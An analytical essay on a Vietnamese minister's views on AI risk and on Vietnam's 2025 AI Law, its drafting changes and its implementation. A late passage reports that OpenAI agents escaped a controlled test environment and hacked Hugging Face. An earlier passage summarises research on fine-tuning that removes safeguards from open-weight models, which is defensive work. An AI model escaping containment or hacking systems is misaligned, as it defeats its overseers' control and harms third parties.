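His other reason for confidence was that AI can solve AI's problems. His two examples were using it to train AI specialists and to detect breaches of AI ethics. The first addresses Vietnam's shortage of skilled people, a real difficulty but hardly comparable to the bomb.

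The second example is more relevant. A program could compare a bank's loan decisions and flag those that seem to treat women unfairly, across far more cases than a human team could read. But people would first have to define unfair treatment, and then check what the program flags. If it examined 10 million proper decisions and wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would face 100,000 false alarms. The program might also miss the same problems as the system it is checking, especially if both are built on the same model. AI can clearly help with supervision, but two examples are weak evidence that it would keep up with dangers as large as those he described.

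### Openness as a way to ensure safety

Hung ended his September speech by saying that AI would free people for creative and higher-value work, where "humans surpass AI". At the end of the December article, he left out the claim that humans surpass AI and called AI an assistant and a colleague. He wrote that humans would learn to live well with AI, as they had with language, which he dated to 70,000 years ago. He suggested that people become more human by confronting the bad sides of technology, perhaps more than by using the good ones. After the passage on living with AI's problems, he added that "how we coexist is our choice", which makes the outcome sound less automatic than yin and yang suggests.

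The most practically important addition is his one-sentence claim that openness is "also a way to ensure safety". In September he had justified open standards and open source as a way to master technology, use other people's knowledge and contribute to humanity. He had already made a similar link to safety in January, when he recommended open technologies to ASEAN ministers. In October he came close to explaining the link when he said that open-source AI improves transparency.

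Research on open-weight models supports part of this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues list transparency among the benefits of such models, but also describe how easily users can tamper with them. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the model can train it further on examples of compliance. The researchers report that existing safeguards struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of such training.

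They instead removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon from the training data, so that the model never learned it. They then tried to teach the missing material to the resulting models, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, and the researchers measured no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

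So a developer can make an open model safer, but has to do the work before release, because openness itself does not make a model safer. The method would also do little about online fraud, because a Vietnamese assistant needs the same fluent language that swindlers exploit.

The best reply on Hung's behalf is that Vietnam mostly uses open models that others have already released. Criminals can download them whatever Vietnam decides, so a ministry that refused to use them would protect nobody and would lose the chance to inspect its own systems. This argument seems right for using open models but is weaker for publishing new ones, particularly if they can do something that existing models cannot. It also conflicts with the nuclear comparison, because someone who thought a technology might be more dangerous than the atomic bomb would not want its most powerful versions to be free for anyone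 to download. Hung's list of pairs includes "open technology and closed technology", which leaves room for exceptions, but he did not say which systems should stay closed.

### Why he spoke more about risk

Until early 2025, the risks Hung named were mostly practical, such as legal mistakes by officials and online fraud. In the autumn of 2025 he named larger risks concerning ethics, employment and social trust, but gave each only a word or two. He did not describe how AI might put people out of work or what would happen to those who lost their jobs.

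Thang was far more specific about the risks at the same conference. He said the most worrying one was losing control of self-learning systems, especially if they develop beyond human understanding and supervision. He also listed biased decisions, invasion of privacy, deepfakes (fake voices and images), cyberattacks and weapons that select and kill targets without human intervention. Hung's statement that humans must make the final decisions applies to several of these risks, but he did not discuss them individually.

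Part of the contrast with earlier years may be due to the sources, because most of the evidence for 2023 and 2024 is short press reports. But that can't explain all of it, because the full text of his April 2024 ASEAN speech survives, and he named no particular danger of AI in it.

His move to the science ministry is a weak explanation. He was already responsible for digital technology in his old post, and the report of the Assembly debate in early 2025, after the move, shows no new attention to AI's dangers. The new job may still have influenced his choice of comparison, because the ministry is also responsible for atomic energy.

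Party policy explains more, although Resolution 57 does not, because it mostly encouraged officials to accept risk. The setting in September was probably more important. The Party academy organised the conference with the ministries of public security, defence and science, and the conference title, in VietNamNet's translation, paired AI's "limitless power" with "unpredictable challenges". Thang asked participants to identify the risks more clearly, as well as the benefits. A minister speaking there had good reason to sound serious about danger. But Hung had already named ethics, jobs and trust at the August forum, and he kept the nuclear comparison when he published under his own name in December.

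The coming law is the explanation that best fits the timing. A minister who asks for a law on AI has to explain what the law is for and which risks it would manage. This would account for the brief list of concerns and the principles on accountability. It accounts less well for the December passage on confronting the bad sides of technology, which goes beyond what he needed to say to get a bill passed and may reflect his own thinking.

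Hung may have changed his mind, but there is little evidence of this in the texts. He did not withdraw any earlier statement, and no report from 2023 or 2024 shows him denying that AI could be dangerous. His advice that Vietnam should move quickly and manage the problems along the way was also much the same as before. The ministry kept to that position after he left. In September 2026 it responded to international calls to slow AI development by saying that Vietnam would keep harnessing AI's benefits while strengthening its ability to govern the risks, according to VietNam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026).

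## The AI Law as a test of his approach, November 2025 to 2026

Hung had promised an AI law by the end of 2025, which left his ministry little time to write one. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the public could comment on the draft until 20 October, the day the National Assembly opened the session at which it was due to pass the law. The Assembly voted 51 days later. The bill changed substantially before the vote, and the changes matter because a law has to settle conflicts that Hung left open in his speeches.

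### From the October drafts to the vote

The October drafts sorted AI systems into four levels of risk and banned those at the top level, "unacceptable" risk. One of them, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), had 56 articles and was headed as a text of Vietnam's National Assembly. It banned social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people's behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated parts of life. It also gave anyone affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to a reasonable explanation.

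VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Hung presented a shorter bill of 36 articles on the Government's behalf on 21 November. He called it a framework law and said its supreme principle was that AI serves humans and does not replace them. Nguyen Thanh Hai chaired the Assembly committee that examined the bill. She wanted it to refer to "harmonizing" regulation and promotion instead of "balancing" them because, much as Hung had suggested with his use of the word "and", she did not see them as opposing goals.

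The Assembly debated the bill on 27 November and passed a revised version on 10 December, with 429 of the 434 voting deputies in favour. The table compares the October drafts, the November bill and the law as passed.

| | October drafts | November bill | AI Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four, the highest banned | Four, the highest banned | Three, plus a list of banned acts |
| Largest fines | A share of global revenue in one draft, no figure in another | VND 2 billion, or 2% of revenue for serious violations | No figure; the Government decides |
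| Coordination | National AI Committee | National AI Committee | The Government, with the science ministry in the lead |
| Who compensates for harm from a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, unless they prove they took all required precautions | Provider and deployer, even without fault | Deployer, even if everyone followed the rules |

A "provider" puts a system on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" uses it in its work.

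The risk levels changed less than they appear to have, because the list of banned acts covers most of what the old top level covered. The fines changed more. The November ceiling of VND 2 billion was worth about $75,800, according to Viet Nam News' *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* (2025). Two per cent of revenue exceeds that sum for any company with sales above roughly $3.8 million. For a company with sales of $10 billion, it comes to $200 million. VietNamNet reported that the bill would count global revenue when a company repeated a violation, so the October idea had survived in part. The final law contains neither the ceiling nor the percentage, so the Assembly left the Government to decide whether fines would be large enough to matter to a large foreign company.

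The National AI Committee was removed from the bill after Nguyen Thi Tuyet Nga, a deputy, complained that its powers were undefined and asked the drafters to justify the committee. The state news agency, VNA, described it as independent, but under the October draft the prime minister would have chaired it and Hung's ministry would have run its daily work. The committee would have given seats to other ministries and outside experts, though it would not have been a watchdog. The ministry responsible for developing AI also became the lead regulator.

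Some protections were dropped with less discussion. The enacted text, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) from Vietnam's National Assembly, does not list social scoring among its banned acts, and it exempts AI used only for defence, security or cryptography. Other public bodies must follow the national ethics framework and publish impact assessments for high-risk systems, with exceptions for secrets and personal data. But the people most exposed to the use of AI by powerful state bodies have lost an explicit ban on social scoring that would have helped them.

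The October drafts also set duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Makers of the most powerful ones would have had to test them for dangerous weaknesses by attacking them, and to notify the authorities before releasing them in Vietnam. Hai's committee was still asking for rules on foundation models in November, but the law mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should help to develop. Their makers must respond to serious incidents, but they have no special duty to test a model before release unless it forms part of a high-risk system. Five days before the vote, Hung had published his warning that AI's problems might be greater than the atomic bomb, yet the law he presented is much better suited to faulty medical software and fake videos than to dangers on that scale.

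### Inputs, use and outcomes

According to VNA, when Hung presented the revised bill on 10 December, he said the state would regulate AI's inputs through data management, its use through law and ethics, and its results through accountability.

The law bans training or running AI on illegally collected or used data, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain the quality of their data. An early October draft, VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025), would have required high-risk systems in key fields to store and process their data in Vietnam. The requirement in the final version covers only important applications in essential fields that the prime minister puts on a list. These must run on national AI infrastructure, which can include private facilities.

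The rules on use depend on the level of risk. High-risk systems could do significant damage to life, health, rights or security. Medium-risk ones could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, and everything else is low-risk. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the ministry of any that are medium- or high-risk.

Users must be able to tell when they are dealing with AI. Providers must add machine-readable marks to the audio, images and video their systems generate. A deployer who publishes a realistic imitation of a real person's face or voice must label it visibly, though a film may carry the label in a way that does not spoil the viewing. These rules are useful against careless deception, but a fraudster who clones a voice to ask the person's family for money will not label it.

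Public bodies must follow the ethics framework, but the law only "encourages" others to apply it, so it is voluntary for private companies.

Under the AI Law, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident. In public administration, the official who makes a decision is responsible for how they use the AI's output. Hung had left open the question of who is accountable in his speeches, and this provision answers it, at least for the state's own decisions.

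VNA reported that the law's strict duties drew on European and South Korean models and that its support for developers resembled Japan's. The European influence is the easiest to see. The law firm Rajah & Tann writes in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* that many of the law's concepts are taken from the EU's AI Act.

The support includes the sandbox, an old idea of Hung's. An October draft said sandbox trials could not replace formal certification. Under the final law, regulators may accept trial results as proof that a system meets the requirements, or use them to reduce or waive a company's duties. This gives companies a much better reason to take part, but a badly designed trial could let an unsafe product skip the ordinary check.

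A new National AI Development Fund can accept risk and spend without regard to the budget year. Start-ups, smaller companies and research groups can receive vouchers for computing power, shared data, Vietnamese language models and testing. In September, Hung had talked about vouchers to help small businesses use Vietnamese AI, but these mainly help people build it. Small companies can also get help with the cost of conformity assessment. This is sensible because a fixed testing bill hurts a start-up more than a company like Viettel.

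### An illustration: a hospital's X-ray program

Suppose a hospital began using a program in 2025 to look for tumours in chest X-rays, and was still using it when the law took effect on 1 March 2026. The company that sells the program is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The provider must first classify the program by risk. A missed tumour can kill a patient, so high risk is the natural classification, but conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems on the prime minister's list. This example assumes that the list includes this kind of program. The provider then prepares a file explaining the classification and notifies the ministry through an online portal.

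The next step is the conformity assessment. If the program is marked for certification on the list, a registered independent body must examine it. Otherwise the provider may do the assessment itself. Either way, the assessment has to confirm that the provider manages risks, controls the quality of its data, keeps technical records and has designed the program so that people can supervise it and step in.

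The hospital must use the program only for its intended purpose and ensure that staff can overrule it. The law does not specify how closely a doctor must check the program's results. If a radiologist has ten seconds for each scan the program has marked as clear, the hospital may comply with the law's wording without providing much of a check.

Health, education and finance systems already in operation have 18 months to comply, until 1 September 2027, as Baker McKenzie notes, and most others have 12. The hospital can keep using its program in the meantime unless the authorities find that the program could cause serious damage. If a second hospital buys a newly launched program in September 2026, that program must pass its assessment before anyone uses it. For a year, patients at the first hospital could therefore have less protection than patients at the second. But requiring immediate compliance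 would have meant switching off working medical tools in March, which might have harmed more people than it helped.

Now suppose the program misses a tumour after the transition, even though the provider and the hospital have both followed the rules. The hospital must compensate the patient. It can recover the money from the provider only if the two have agreed to this, and a large hospital may be better able to negotiate such a clause than a small clinic. The patient is better off than under ordinary fault rules, because they do not have to prove whether the software company, the hospital or the doctor made the mistake.

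The compensation rule is the clearest answer yet to who pays, a question Hung's 2019 case for sandboxes had left open, but it has two weaknesses. The October draft would have required insurance or a similar guarantee, while the law only encourages it, so the patient's compensation depends on the hospital having the money. The law also postpones "compliance duties" for existing systems but does not specify whether this delays the compensation rule too.

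### Objections and answers

Deputies generally supported the bill, and several of their objections changed it. VNA's *Bill lays legal groundwork for responsible AI development* (2025) reports Nga's objection that the bill had no article on prohibited acts. The final law has one, which bans, among other things, systems that exploit the weaknesses of children, elderly people, disabled people or ethnic minorities to harm them. The ban also partly meets deputies' calls for better protection of vulnerable groups.

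Another deputy, Lo Thi Luyen, asked how the drafters would handle children's access to AI, noting that some countries set a minimum age of 13. The law sets no minimum age, but it requires AI in education to suit learners' age and development. This helps in the classroom but not when a child uses a chatbot on a phone.

Both Nga and Hai's committee worried that the law would overlap with others on science, data and digital technology. Hung had told the Assembly that the bill would take over and abolish the AI rules in the Digital Technology Industry Law. It did, repealing a chapter that deputies had passed less than six months earlier. This removed the most obvious overlap, but companies still have to consult the science law to run a trial and the data laws to train a model.

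The committee also asked for principles for assessing AI's effects on society, including jobs, and for measures to address them. VNA's account of Hung's December report does not mention a reply. The law provides training and scholarships for AI specialists, but nothing specifically for workers whom AI replaces. Hung had named employment as a risk that autumn, so there is a clear gap between what he said and what the Government proposed.

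The committee warned that a high-risk system could cause a serious cybersecurity incident even if a company used it only internally. The final law covers research and development in principle, but its main safety checks apply when someone puts a system into use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the kind of incident the committee had warned about. Its AI agents had escaped a controlled environment during an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, as VietNam News later reported.

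The haste also left parts of the law vague. Baker McKenzie found many unclear points, including the criteria for classifying risk, the thresholds for reporting incidents and the procedure for conformity assessment, so a company might not know from the law alone what to do on 1 March. Hung defended the haste by saying there was broad consensus that the law was urgent, and deputies did say that Vietnam might otherwise fall behind.

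Hung defended this reliance on later rules as a way to keep the law from becoming obsolete, saying the prime minister could update the high-risk list in "real time". The committee accepted the method but expected the law to need amending soon anyway. Hung's argument is convincing for the list, because nobody in 2025 could name every system that would be dangerous in 2028. It is much weaker for fines, because the right maximum penalty does not change every few months and the Assembly already had a figure to consider.

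### After Hung

Hung was minister for only the first five weeks that the law was in force. Some of the preparation took place under him, since his ministry had opened consultation on the high-risk list on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister issued Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. At the handover to Vu Hai Quan on 9 April, he told officials to be "output-oriented" and to serve people and businesses. Hoang's (2026) account, *Transfer of responsibilities for the Minister of Science and Technology*, includes no remarks by him about AI rules.

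The detailed rules arrived under his successor. Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May, requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain a risk management system suited to the purpose and scale of use, as Nam Dương explains in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* The prime minister issued the list of high-risk systems on 30 June, and it took effect on 15 August, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Vietnam produced these rules far faster than its general sandbox, which took six years. Still, the X-ray company in the example would have spent the first four of its 18 months waiting to learn whether its product was on the list.

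The list names 46 systems, most of them in transport (Viet Nam News, *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*, 2026). The other sectors are education, health care, banking, justice, and ethnic and religious affairs (Thuy Dung, *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). One entry covers systems that automatically test and rank learners. Employment is not among the sectors, although the EU's AI Act treats software for choosing job applicants as high-risk. The prime minister can add employment without a new law, and doing so would be a good test of Hung's case for flexibility.

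Progress on the sandbox is harder to judge. In October 2026, Tran Anh Tu, a deputy department director at the ministry, explained how companies could enter trials of Vietnamese generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Depending on the case, a provincial government, a ministry or the public security ministry may issue the trial certificate. According to Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026), the certificate sets the trial's area, duration and scale and any exemptions from the ordinary rules, but it does not entitle the company to launch the product afterwards.

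These limits are very close to the "fixed timeframe and space" that Hung proposed in 2019. The science law governs liability and can exempt participants, though Tu stressed that they still bear some responsibility. But an official's explanation of how to apply is not evidence that companies have learned from a trial or that regulators have written better rules because of one.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for companies to improve AI models more slowly so that they would have time to make them safe. The research institute of Quan's ministry replied that one incident, the OpenAI escape, did not show that AI in general was out of control. It pointed to the AI Law and said that legal liability "does not shift to the machine", however autonomous a system becomes.

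The institute's point about liability is true, and it matches what Hung had argued about human responsibility. But it mostly concerns who answers for harm afterwards, while Amodei was asking how to prevent a dangerous system from causing it. Vietnam cannot set the pace of American laboratories, but it could require their most powerful models to pass tests before release in Vietnam. The October drafts proposed this requirement, but the final law does not include it.

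Quan has been more willing to restrict AI in schools. In November 2026 he supported limiting and possibly banning younger students' use of it, because he feared relying on it too much would weaken their independent thinking, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam's science minister backs possible AI ban for younger students* (2026). Luyen had asked about children's access a year earlier, and the law left the matter open.
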